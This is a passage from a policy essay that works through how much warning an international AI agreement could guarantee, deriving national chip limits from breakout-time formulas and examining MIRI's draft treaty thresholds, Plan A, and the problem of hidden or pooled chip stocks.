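The Iran deal had a smaller version of this problem. Iran's stored IR-2m centrifuges could have made the twelve-month estimate about 1.6 times too long. To guarantee an actual year after allowing for that error alone, the negotiators would have needed a target of about nineteen months.

The multiplication covers uncertainty about the violator, but it does not explain why the other countries need a year. The author concedes that this figure is somewhat arbitrary, as any threshold would be, and adds that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. That is a weak reason, since governments can call an emergency meeting within days. A better reason is that a year leaves several months to confirm a violation and decide on a response even if detection is slow, as in the nine-month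 example above.

Any choice of warning period will probably be somewhat arbitrary. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections. Governments could get stuck in the same way over whether the warning period should be one year or three. If each published its estimate for every part of the period, they would at least know what they disagreed about.

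The two-to-three-year target is also hard to reach. The essay's author believes that, at the current pace, fully autonomous AI self-improvement is only one to two years away, so freezing AI at today's level would miss a three-year target and probably a two-year one. Deleting the most advanced private models would add only six to eight months, which is how far the author estimates they are ahead of models that anyone can download. That would bring the warning period to 18 to 32 months, and tighter limits on chips would have to make up any remaining shortfall.

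### Which danger the period is measured to

The essay counts two capabilities as dangerous. One is fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. The other is the ability to help someone carry out a biological attack, for instance by creating and releasing a new virus. A country may be much closer to developing one than the other.

Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent utilisation. Starting from its permitted models, it needs 2 × 10^26 more FLOP to reach the biological capability, or 3 × 10^27 more to reach self-improvement. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones or even which capability is closer. Under these assumptions, the country would be 58 days from the biological capability and nearly two and a half years from self-improvement. An agreement that measured breakout time only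 to self-improvement would appear to meet the essay's target, but it would give less than two months' warning of a model that could help with a biological attack.

Measuring the warning period to the nearer danger is safer but requires a much larger cut in chips. To extend the 58 days to nearly two and a half years, the country would have to give up fourteen-fifteenths of its chips, leaving about 6,700. Governments might prefer to delete the models closest to posing the biological danger and use the chip limit to guard against self-improvement, but that would work only if they could identify those models.

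Choosing a later endpoint can also make the warning period look longer without changing the limits. The negotiators counted the time until Iran had the uranium, a stage that inspectors could watch. Levite reports estimates, based on documents that Israeli agents stole in 2018, that Iran's earlier weapons work had brought it within 18 to 24 months of fielding an arsenal once it had the uranium. If the negotiators had counted up to the arsenal, they could have advertised the same limits as giving two and a half to three years.

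For AI, the corresponding stage is probably the training run, because it occupies many chips for a long time. Copying the finished model is much harder to detect. Daley argues that if inspectors detect a forbidden run only after the violator has trained and copied the model, they provide "information, not a warning". The endpoint should therefore come before the weights are complete, even if the violator would still need months to do harm with them.

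### Objections to any fixed period

A long warning is useless to governments that will not act on it. PJ Media calls the time governments need to acknowledge a violation and agree on a response the "diplomatic breakout time". Its example is North Korea, which had been under UN sanctions since 2006 and was still building nuclear weapons almost nine years later. If the decision can take that long, no realistic breakout time is long enough. Brundage makes a related point that an international inspectorate for AI could establish the facts but not tell governments what to do about a country that refuses to follow the rules.

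Agreeing on the response beforehand could make the decision much faster. Daley wants the parties to settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and how they will respond, starting with penalties such as stricter inspections or a loss of market access. Plan A relies on a response within days. A faster decision would also allow looser limits. If it cut the total time needed from twelve months to seven, a country could keep about 70 per cent more chips, assuming its speed is proportional to the number of chips.

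But the penalties still have to stop the violator, and Goldston's doubt about sanctions applies here too. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage may accept the loss of a market. The September essay says that a robust pause would include physical attacks on especially dangerous violators and their data centres. Its one year of real warning depends heavily on a response that it does not work out, which is a serious gap if the violator has nuclear weapons.

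A longer period also means giving up more of AI's benefits. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, list slower benefits among its disadvantages. If speed is proportional to the number of chips, tripling the breakout time means keeping a third of them. A country that accepts a three-year target to be sure of one year gives up two-thirds of the chips a one-year target would allow, only because the estimate might be wrong. Reducing the possible error from a factor of three to a factor of 1.5 would let it keep twice as many chips.

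Very strict limits may also make an agreement less durable. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects governments to change their views on AI's risks and benefits faster than their views on most other policy issues. If the agreement gives them no plausible way out, they become more likely to violate it.

Finke proposes a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period based on how long data centres take to build. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build its data centres. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members bound by a longer notice period might fall behind before they were free to respond.

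Finke wants the notice to be short enough for a member to leave in time, but the warning period should be long enough for the other members to stop it. Both are possible if the limits on chips and weights stay in force until the notice expires. A country that left lawfully would then give four months' notice on top of its breakout time. The notice cannot count towards the guaranteed minimum, however, because a country that cheated would give none.

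Although a long warning period has costs, a period of a few months would work only with near-continuous monitoring and a response agreed in advance. In the example at the start of this section, three months would pass before the first inspection. Even with instant detection, three months would leave governments little time to check each other's evidence and try diplomacy before turning to force. The choice between one year and three years depends on how much negotiators trust the estimate.

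### Warning without a limit on capability

Daley argues that warning is worth having even if countries will not accept any limit on how capable their AI becomes. He considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size before it starts and let monitors follow it. Both could keep building stronger systems, but each would be less likely to face a sudden advance by the other, and so have less reason to begin an emergency mobilisation because of a rumour.

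This bargain is easier to accept, but Daley attaches conditions. Both countries must expect development to continue, and neither can believe that a small lead would give it a lasting monopoly. A leader that did believe this would have little reason to take part, because advance notice would help its rival. The cost of emergency mobilisation must also outweigh what a country could gain by hiding its work.

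Such an agreement would not guarantee a minimum breakout time, because without limits on chips or models, a country could be weeks from a dangerous system on the day it declared a large training run. The likely response would also differ, since a rival that learned of the run might start its own. Having that option may reassure a government that mainly fears falling behind, but it offers much less to those who fear the system itself, because the rival's run could soon produce a second one.

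## From a warning period to a national limit on chips

Once negotiators have chosen a warning period, they can run the breakout formula backwards to find the largest stock of chips that still guarantees it. Leaving aside any head start from stored models, the answer is

**N = C ÷ (p × u × (T − s))**

As before, C is the training compute required and u is the utilisation. N is now the number of H100-equivalents a country may hold, T is the warning period, and p is the peak speed of one H100-equivalent. The set-up time, s, is the part of the warning period that a violator would spend preparing its chips before training could start. The formula and the limits calculated from it here are illustrative, and nobody has proposed them.

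### The limit for a single training run

Suppose the dangerous system requires 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With p at 10^15 FLOP per second and u at 0.4, one H100-equivalent performs about 1.26 × 10^22 useful operations in a year. A country with 39,600 H100-equivalents (5 × 10^26 ÷ 1.26 × 10^22) would therefore need a year to train the system.

| Warning period | Set-up time | Limit (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
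| 1 year | none | 39,600 |
| 1 year | 3 months | 52,800 |
| 3 years | none | 13,200 |
| 3 years | 3 months | 14,400 |

Unless the agreement keeps chips physically apart, the safe value for the set-up time s is zero, because a violator whose chips already sit in a working data centre does not need to install hardware or build a data centre. Negotiators will be tempted to assume a longer time, since every extra month lets everyone keep more chips, but the evidence for a long set-up time is getting weaker. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that new hardware took about three months to go from delivery to earning money. By the end of that year the wait was down to weeks, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. Building a whole data centre takes longer, but Berg and Ho (2025) say in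 *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that xAI built Colossus in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be impressive.

The stipulated value of C matches the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Companies now disclose so little about their models that there have probably been larger runs without public estimates. Another year of fivefold growth would bring the largest run to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a limit based on that figure would be 198,000 H100-equivalents.

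Grok 4 has not caused a catastrophe, so a dangerous system built with the same methods would presumably need more compute than Grok 4 did. With better methods, it might need less. The running example's value of C therefore serves to illustrate the calculation, not to predict how much compute a dangerous system would need.

The 40 per cent utilisation is a common assumption, which Berg and Ho also use. A South Korean project allows a rough check. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the model A.X K1. A group led by SK Telecom trained it for about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. The model uses 33 billion of its parameters at a time, and its training text came to about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. By the usual rule of six operations per active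 parameter per token, one pass through that text took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That implies utilisation of between 20 and 31 per cent, given a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip.

If every violator did as badly, the limit could rise to between 52,000 and 78,000. But an agreement has to allow for a violator that does well, and a government that put its best engineers on a secret project might beat 40 per cent.

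### When research is the bottleneck

So far this section has assumed that the violator already knows how to build the dangerous system and needs only to run one long training job. A country that still has to invent the methods would use most of its chips for experiments, and adding chips would speed up that work less than one might expect because some experiments cannot start until others have finished. Berg and Ho point out that large jumps in scale need trial runs first, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and required far more human effort than expected.

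A simple way to describe this is to let the speed of research grow as the number of chips raised to a power e, between 0 and 1:

**speed ∝ N^e, so breakout time ∝ 1 ÷ N^e**

To make the breakout time k times as long, a country must divide its stock of chips by k^(1/e). If e is 1, as in the training formula, halving the stock doubles the time. If e is 0.5, halving the stock lengthens the time by only 41 per cent, and the country must give up three-quarters of its chips to double the time.

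Nobody has measured e well. Gan assumes it is 0.5. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. That implies an e of about 0.7, since 10^0.7 is roughly 5. At that value, doubling the breakout time means dividing the stock by about 2.7. The next table starts from 39,600 H100-equivalents giving one year and shows how far the stock must fall to give more.

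| Warning period | e = 1 | e = 0.7 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39,600 | 39,600 | 39,600 |
| 2 years | 19,800 | 14,700 | 9,900 |
| 3 years | 13,200 | 8,200 | 4,400 |

The September essay's preference for three years over one therefore requires a larger cut in chips than it seems to. If research is the bottleneck and e is 0.5, a country could keep only one-ninth as many chips under a three-year target as under a one-year target.

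A low e is also reassuring in one respect, because a violator that suddenly gains chips speeds up less. Suppose the leading company in a country has 2 million H100-equivalents and is 18 months from a dangerous system, which is the middle of the September essay's range for self-improving AI. Its government then breaks the agreement and gives the company every chip in the country. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American chips like this would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. With a fivefold increase, the 18 months would shrink to about eight if e is 0.5, just under six if e is 0.7, and three and a half if progress sped up in proportion to the number of chips.

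To extend the same country's breakout time to three years, the agreement would have to limit its whole stock to 500,000 H100-equivalents if e is 0.5, or about 740,000 if e is 0.7. Both limits are far higher than the 13,200 that the training formula gives for three years, because this country does not yet know how to build the system and would spend most of that time finding out. Once it has learned or stolen the method, only the training run is left and the limit of 13,200 applies. Inspectors cannot see whether a country has reached that point, so a cautious negotiator would use the lower limit.

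### The limit beside the chips that already exist

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to put the American share of the computing power sold since 2022 at 72 per cent and the Chinese share at about 10 per cent. Those shares of the 20 million come to about 14.4 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 2 million for China. The Chinese figure is less certain, because Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million by the end of 2025. The record for a single site rose from 80,000 in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025, according to Epoch AI.

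| Holder | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the one-year limit | Time to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, end of 2025 | 14.4 million | 364 | 1 day |
| China, end of 2025 | 2 million | 51 | 7 days |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 43 | 9 days |
| Largest single site, June 2025 | 300,000 | 8 | 7 weeks |
| Largest single site, August 2024 | 80,000 | 2 | 6 months |
| The illustrative limit | 39,600 | 1 | 1 year |

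The shortest times are theoretical, because no one could spread a single training run across every chip in the United States at 40 per cent utilisation. The chips sit in many data centres and belong to rival companies. Even so, a one-year limit would require the United States to give up 99.7 per cent of its chips and China 98 per cent. The largest data centre as of August 2024 would by itself hold twice a country's allowance.

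The gap has since widened. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that world computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, which is fifty times the limit.

The limit would barely affect most other countries. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has somewhat more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to CNAS, and a recent addition to a French national supercomputer has 112 AMD accelerators. These countries matter more in combination, because a limit on each country guarantees a year only if each acts alone. Three allies that pooled their full allowances could finish the run in four months. An agreement would have to count close allies as one holder or set each country's limit low enough to allow for partners.

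### What civilian use needs

More than a billion people now use AI services, which run on the same chips. If a billion people each use 10,000 tokens a day, counting everything the model reads and any reasoning it does before answering, they use 10 trillion tokens a day in total. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 200 billion operations per token, so this use would require roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day. In 250 days, ordinary use would require as much computation as the forbidden training run.

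Chips running chatbots spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. At 10 per cent utilisation, the job would keep about 230,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock, nearly six times the limit for one country. A model a tenth of the size would need only 23,000, which is within the limit. On these invented but plausible inputs, chatbots could still run under the limit, but their users would have to move to much smaller models, and little computing power would be left for anything else.

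AI agents that write software use far more tokens than a person chatting, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Older uses of AI also need many chips. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and outside estimates from the middle of that year suggested that roughly half its chips were used to choose the posts and advertisements people see. If that split still held at the end of the year, Meta's feeds alone used nearly 30 times the limit.

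### Cutting the whole stock or counting only some of it

Negotiators could respond by applying the limit to every AI chip in the country. That rule would be simple to state but ruinous for the companies that own the chips. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year. The other option is to leave civilian chips alone and count only those that a violator could quickly switch to training.

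The requirements of the second option follow from the set-up term in the formula. A country with 39,600 chips and twelve months has a budget of about 475,000 chip-months. A chip that is ready on the first day uses twelve chip-months, while one that takes nine months to convert uses three and so counts as a quarter of a ready chip. The country could therefore hold 30,000 chips ready for training and another 38,400 that take nine months to convert.

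That concession is useful, but it falls far short of covering civilian demand. If a country had a million civilian chips and no others, each could train for only about two weeks before the budget ran out, so converting them would have to take eleven and a half months. For the 14.4 million in the United States, conversion would have to take all but a day of the year. CoreWeave needs only weeks to install new hardware, and rewiring chips that are already running should not take much longer.

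A fast response could substitute for slow conversion. If inspectors could detect the diversion of a million chips and shut them off within two weeks, those chips would never finish the run, however quickly the violator had converted them. For the whole American stock, the deadline would be about a day. Governments that need months to confirm a violation and agree on a response cannot meet either deadline, so a large civilian stock is compatible with the guarantee only if monitoring is nearly continuous and shut-off is nearly automatic.

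Chips that serve customers could also be used for AI research, because they already run AI models that can be set to work on it without rewiring. If AI agents do much of the research, almost every chip that serves the public could be used in a violation from the first day, and a rule that exempts chips unsuited to training would exempt chips that are useful to the violator. Separating the two kinds of chip might work against a violator that only has to run one big training job, but if the violator has to do research first, the limit needs to count the whole stock of chips.

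### Why the limit has to count performance

A limit on the number of chips would give every country a reason to replace old chips with faster ones. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A country that filled an allowance of 39,600 chips with TPUv7s would cut its breakout time from twelve months to just over five. The Iran deal guarded against a similar problem by limiting the type of centrifuge as well as the number.

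Counting chips would also treat countries unequally. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, because export controls have left it with weaker chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's customs data. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Equal limits on chip numbers would leave China with much less computing power than the United States, giving it strong reason to refuse.

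Electricity is easier to observe from outside than chips are, but it is a poor substitute for chips as the basis of a limit. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while their computing power grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Each gigawatt therefore supported nearly 80 per cent more computing power than two years earlier, and a fixed limit in gigawatts would have allowed that much more.

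H100-equivalents compare chips only by their theoretical peak speed, but running AI agents also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the same year that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6, so each H100-equivalent could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. If agents do the research, a country could speed up its breakout considerably by swapping its chips for ones better suited to agents, without exceeding its limit. An agreement would therefore probably need a second measure for agent work.

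### Which inputs are least certain

The peak speed in the formula depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. The 10^15 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. In the coarser 8-bit format, which the Korean project used for training, an H100 reaches 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A violator training in 8-bit at the same utilisation would finish in half the time, so the one-year limit would have to fall to about 20,000 chips. At the other extreme, if a violator reached only 20 per cent of the 16-bit peak and needed three months to set up, the limit could be about 106,000. With C fixed, these technical choices change the limit by a factor of about five.

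The exponent e matters little for small changes in the warning period, but its effect grows with the size of the change. When the period goes from one year to three, the permitted stock is nearly twice as large with an exponent of 0.7 as with 0.5. Both values describe research with very large numbers of chips, and nobody knows whether either would still hold after a cut of several hundredfold.

C is far less certain than any of these. If C were 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, the one-year limit would be about 790 H100-equivalents, fewer than the Korean project used. Berg and Ho calculate that an American national project could manage a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. If C were that high, the limit would be nearly 16 million H100-equivalents. The United States held fewer than that at the end of 2025, so it would not have had to give up any chips. Two governments could agree on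 the warning period, the utilisation and every other input except C, and still disagree about whether any cut is necessary.

A cautious agreement would therefore set C at the low end of what experts consider possible. It would lower C further for any models a country has stored and as algorithms improve, then subtract an allowance for chips that inspectors have not found.

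## Chips outside inspection: small clusters and hidden stocks

Some chips would stay outside inspection under any agreement. Negotiators may exempt small users, because nobody can inspect every university laboratory and start-up. A government may also conceal chips. Exempt and concealed chips both shorten the breakout time, since a country that breaks the agreement can use all its chips. MIRI's draft agreement has the most detailed rules for small users, and the Plan A team has published an estimate of how many chips a government could conceal.

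### The limits in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. The draft agreement limits the total compute of a training run and allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside declared, monitored sites. The table gives the training limits and how long 16 H100s would take to reach each one at 50 per cent utilisation.

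| Training compute | What the draft requires above it | Time on 16 H100s, 16-bit | Time on 16 H100s, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of models older than the agreement | 5 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training at all | 4 years | 2 years |

Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they would accept only training methods on an agreed list. If the model began to show worrying abilities, the agreement's technical body could order a pause.

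MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains these numbers. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. The ban therefore starts below the compute used to train the best models of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier that year, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars. MIRI also expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time a run of that size would produce a stronger model. Even so, MIRI calls it a gamble to assume that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence.

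The two lower limits have more practical purposes. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues see no way to stop people using those models, but they think an agreement could prevent large modifications. The 10^23 limit is meant to do this. The 10^22 limit is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Inspectors could also monitor the runs above it to see how much AI was still improving despite the draft's ban on most research into better training methods.

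The limit of 16 chips is based partly on how long a run would take. The notes to the draft calculate that such a cluster would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which they describe as "somewhat impractical". These figures assume 8-bit arithmetic; with 16-bit arithmetic, reaching 10^24 would take four years. MIRI adds that a 730-day run would be longer than any before it and might be detected.

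This is effectively a breakout time, but it covers only one cluster and measures only the time to reach the treaty's own threshold, which MIRI chose because it expects models of that size to be safe. The same cluster would need about 2,000 years in 16-bit arithmetic to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of the running example.

### From one cluster to a country

Ten clusters of 16 H100s working together would reach 10^24 FLOP in under five months, and a hundred would do it in two weeks. About 2,000 clusters, or nearly 32,000 chips, could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025, so the 2,000 clusters would cost about a billion dollars, which a large government could easily afford.

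Pooling clusters in this way would break the draft's rules. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if they have a fast enough connection, or if their owners network them to work on the same task. The draft also bans research into training methods that would work across scattered sites. But a government that has decided to break the agreement will break these rules too. The draft does not limit how many small clusters a country may contain, so the cluster limit would not slow that government's pooling.

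A national limit therefore guarantees a warning period for the whole country only if it counts the exempt chips. Under the previous section's one-year limit of 39,600 H100-equivalents, a country with 15,000 in small clusters could keep only 24,600 in its declared data centres.

Scher and colleagues do not expect many chips to remain unaccounted for once countries have registered the larger clusters, and they ask governments only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a July 2026 interview about Plan A, report that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The remaining 1 per cent would be 200,000 of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025, or five times one country's limit. Those chips have many owners in many countries, and no single government could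 collect them all, but negotiators would still have to count them.

### Whether 16 is too low

When MIRI published the draft, one reader objected that a limit of 16 H100s was too low. The reader argued that the largest known training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and that 16 H100s would need 2,000 years to match them, longer than any agreement would last. The reader proposed limiting clusters to a size that would need 50 years instead. Even if algorithms became ten times better, that would allow about 64 H100s.

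MIRI's side replied that the two calculations have different endpoints. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the figure in the objection, and this difference accounts for most of the disagreement. A cluster of 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, or in six months with 8-bit arithmetic. Whether a cluster of that size is safe depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs, which neither side knows.

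The objection and the reply both treat each cluster in isolation. If a country can combine its clusters, its total number of chips matters more than the size of each cluster, which mainly affects how easily inspectors can find it. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that a limit of 16 chips per cluster probably cannot be monitored reliably. A limit of 1,000 would be easier to police, but 32 unmonitored clusters of that size could complete the training run in the running example within a year. Raising the limit per cluster would be safe only with a firm limit on the number of clusters.

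Finding the small clusters would also take time. The draft requires each country to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, but its appendix on locating chips allows authorities two years to cover those of 100 or fewer. Under the appendix's expected timeline, authorities would cover clusters above 10,000 on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth. Until the rest were covered, inspectors could only estimate how many chips a country held in clusters of 16 to 100.

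Other readers objected to the training limits in comments on MIRI's explanation of them. One noted that the ban starts at a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP at which California's law classifies a model as frontier. The same reader suspected that politicians had chosen the two legal thresholds for political feasibility, and MIRI partly agreed. Another thought superintelligence might be possible with only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours. No government could enforce a limit that low, so this reader thought a plan should not depend on one. If the reader is right about the compute, no limit on chips could guarantee a warning period either.

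### Why the draft leaves most chips in place

The draft does not limit how many chips a country may hold in its monitored data centres. According to its figures, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass the prohibited threshold of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. If a country expelled the inspectors and switched such a site to training, the others would have almost no time before it passed the threshold, although it might still need much longer to build a dangerous system.

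Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They write that if countries dismantled their chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much longer to intervene. They decided against this because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, and because shutting off all AI chips would lose the benefits of existing AI. Their draft includes smaller steps to lengthen the breakout time. The United States and China, as the founding members of its governing council, could limit annual chip production so that no country builds up a stockpile. A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender its large clusters or permanently disable them.

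The draft relies on a fast response instead of a long warning. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then called for an inspection, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could therefore reach a suspected site about six days after the complaint, plus the time the council took to decide.

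That decision is a weak point because the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other would have to rely on its intelligence services and, as a last resort, on sabotage or a military strike, which the draft explicitly permits. This may be enough for a declared data centre, since inspectors are already inside and everyone knows where it is, but it is much less reassuring for chips whose location nobody else knows.

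### Subtracting the hidden stock

Hidden chips reduce the number a country can safely declare:

**declared stock allowed = total limit − hidden stock**

If the total limit is 39,600 chips and a country has 10,000 hidden, it may declare at most 29,600. If the hidden stock reaches 39,600, the declared stock must be zero. Above that, no limit on declared chips can guarantee a year's warning, because the hidden chips alone could finish the run in less than a year.

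Real stocks of unaccounted-for chips may already be that large. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a range that overlaps with Epoch AI's later estimate. An agreement might bring many of these chips into declared sites. But if 100,000 remained uncounted, China's breakout time in the running example could not exceed five months, even if it gave up every chip it declared.

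Plan A includes the most careful estimate of what a government could conceal. In the scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029. The estimate assumes that China began competently diverting chips a year before the deal, and that the United States carried out Plan A's policies competently too. Under those conditions, the group thinks China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

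The median estimate is that China could start the project with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million, assuming about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the beginning of 2029. The median doesn't account for the chance that other countries discover the project later, so China might not be able to keep that many.

The next table applies these figures to the running example, at 40 per cent utilisation.

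| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | Declared stock that still gives one year | Time for the hidden chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,600 | – |
| 10,000 | 29,600 | 4 years |
| 30,000 | 9,600 | 16 months |
| 100,000 | No ceiling works | 5 months |
| 200,000 (low end of the estimate) | No ceiling works | 10 weeks |
| 1.5 million (median) | No ceiling works | 10 days |
| 2.8 million (high end) | No ceiling works | 5 days |

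Inspectors would have to find more than 97 per cent of the hidden chips at the median, and 80 per cent even at the low end, before any declared stock was compatible with a year's warning. Three years' warning would be harder to guarantee, because the total limit falls to 13,200 chips and a hidden stock of 10,000 uses up three-quarters of it.

The result depends heavily on how much compute the dangerous system needs. A violator with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need a year to perform about 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP, 38 times as much as the largest run with a public estimate. If the system required more than 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP, even the median hidden stock would leave a year's warning and some room for declared chips. If it required 5 × 10^26 FLOP or less, the guarantee would fail by a wide margin.

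An earlier agreement would face fewer hidden chips. If a government could have hidden the same percentages of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it would have had 20,000 to 280,000 hidden chips. With 20,000 hidden, a one-year guarantee would have left room for 19,600 declared chips. The comparison is rough because it assumes the hidden share stays the same as the total grows, and Epoch AI's lowest estimate for smuggling into China was already higher than 280,000.

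### Slower than the open projects

The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project using hidden chips would be too slow to matter for years. In the branch of its scenario that includes such a project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of the world has about 200 million, and companies use about half of those for AI research. Since computing power drives much of the progress in AI, the hidden researchers fall further behind over time. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, rounds the hidden share to 1.5 per cent and reports the group's conclusion that a covert project would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

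The times of ten days and a decade differ so much for about the same number of chips because the ten days cover only the training run, while the decade also includes the research that comes first. If the research exponent from the previous section is 0.5, 1.5 million chips would need about eight years to do research that 100 million could do in one. If it is 0.7, they would need about 19 years. These figures are only illustrative, but a decade falls between them.

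Plan A makes AI research public, so a covert project could use any new method the open projects published. The group accepts this and tries to limit the damage by restricting improvements in algorithms and letting AI advance mainly through additional computing power, which a hidden project cannot copy. This approach would still have trouble if researchers found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, a case one participant raised in a discussion of the scenario by the AI Futures Project and its readers. Once the American and Chinese governments both knew the method, each could secretly run it on hidden chips. The open projects' research advantage would then matter little, and the breakout time would be closer to ten days than to ten years.

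A hidden project's slower pace is reassuring if the main worry is that a rival will pull ahead. Under Plan A, a government that hid half a million chips would spend years building AI weaker than what its competitors already used legally, and would risk discovery for very little gain.

The comparison no longer applies under a pause, because the open projects stop advancing and the covert project only has to reach a fixed level of capability. Strict national limits increase the covert project's advantage. If every country obeyed a ceiling of 39,600 H100-equivalents, a hidden stock of 1.5 million would be 38 times as large as any rival's legal stock, and the covert project would be the fastest in the world. One participant in the debate over Plan A made the same point about dismantling the chip industry, saying that 100,000 hidden chips give little strategic advantage where legal computing power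 is plentiful but might give a great deal where it is scarce.

Scher and colleagues disagree with the AI Futures Project, arguing that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. The absolute number is the right measure for guaranteeing a warning period, because the formula includes only the violator's chips. The share matters for judging whether cheating would be worthwhile. A negotiator who relies on the AI Futures Project's reply is promising that no violator can reach the dangerous capability first, rather than that nobody can reach it within a year.

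Some critics of Plan A worry less about hidden chips because they doubt that a government would use them. They argue that a government afraid enough of AI to sign such a deal might be too afraid to build it in secret, and would have to expect spies to expose the project and bombing to follow. Others reply that each side could still gain from having a slightly stronger AI than its rival, even if both feared the technology. Both arguments concern governments' intentions, which a warning period is not meant to measure.

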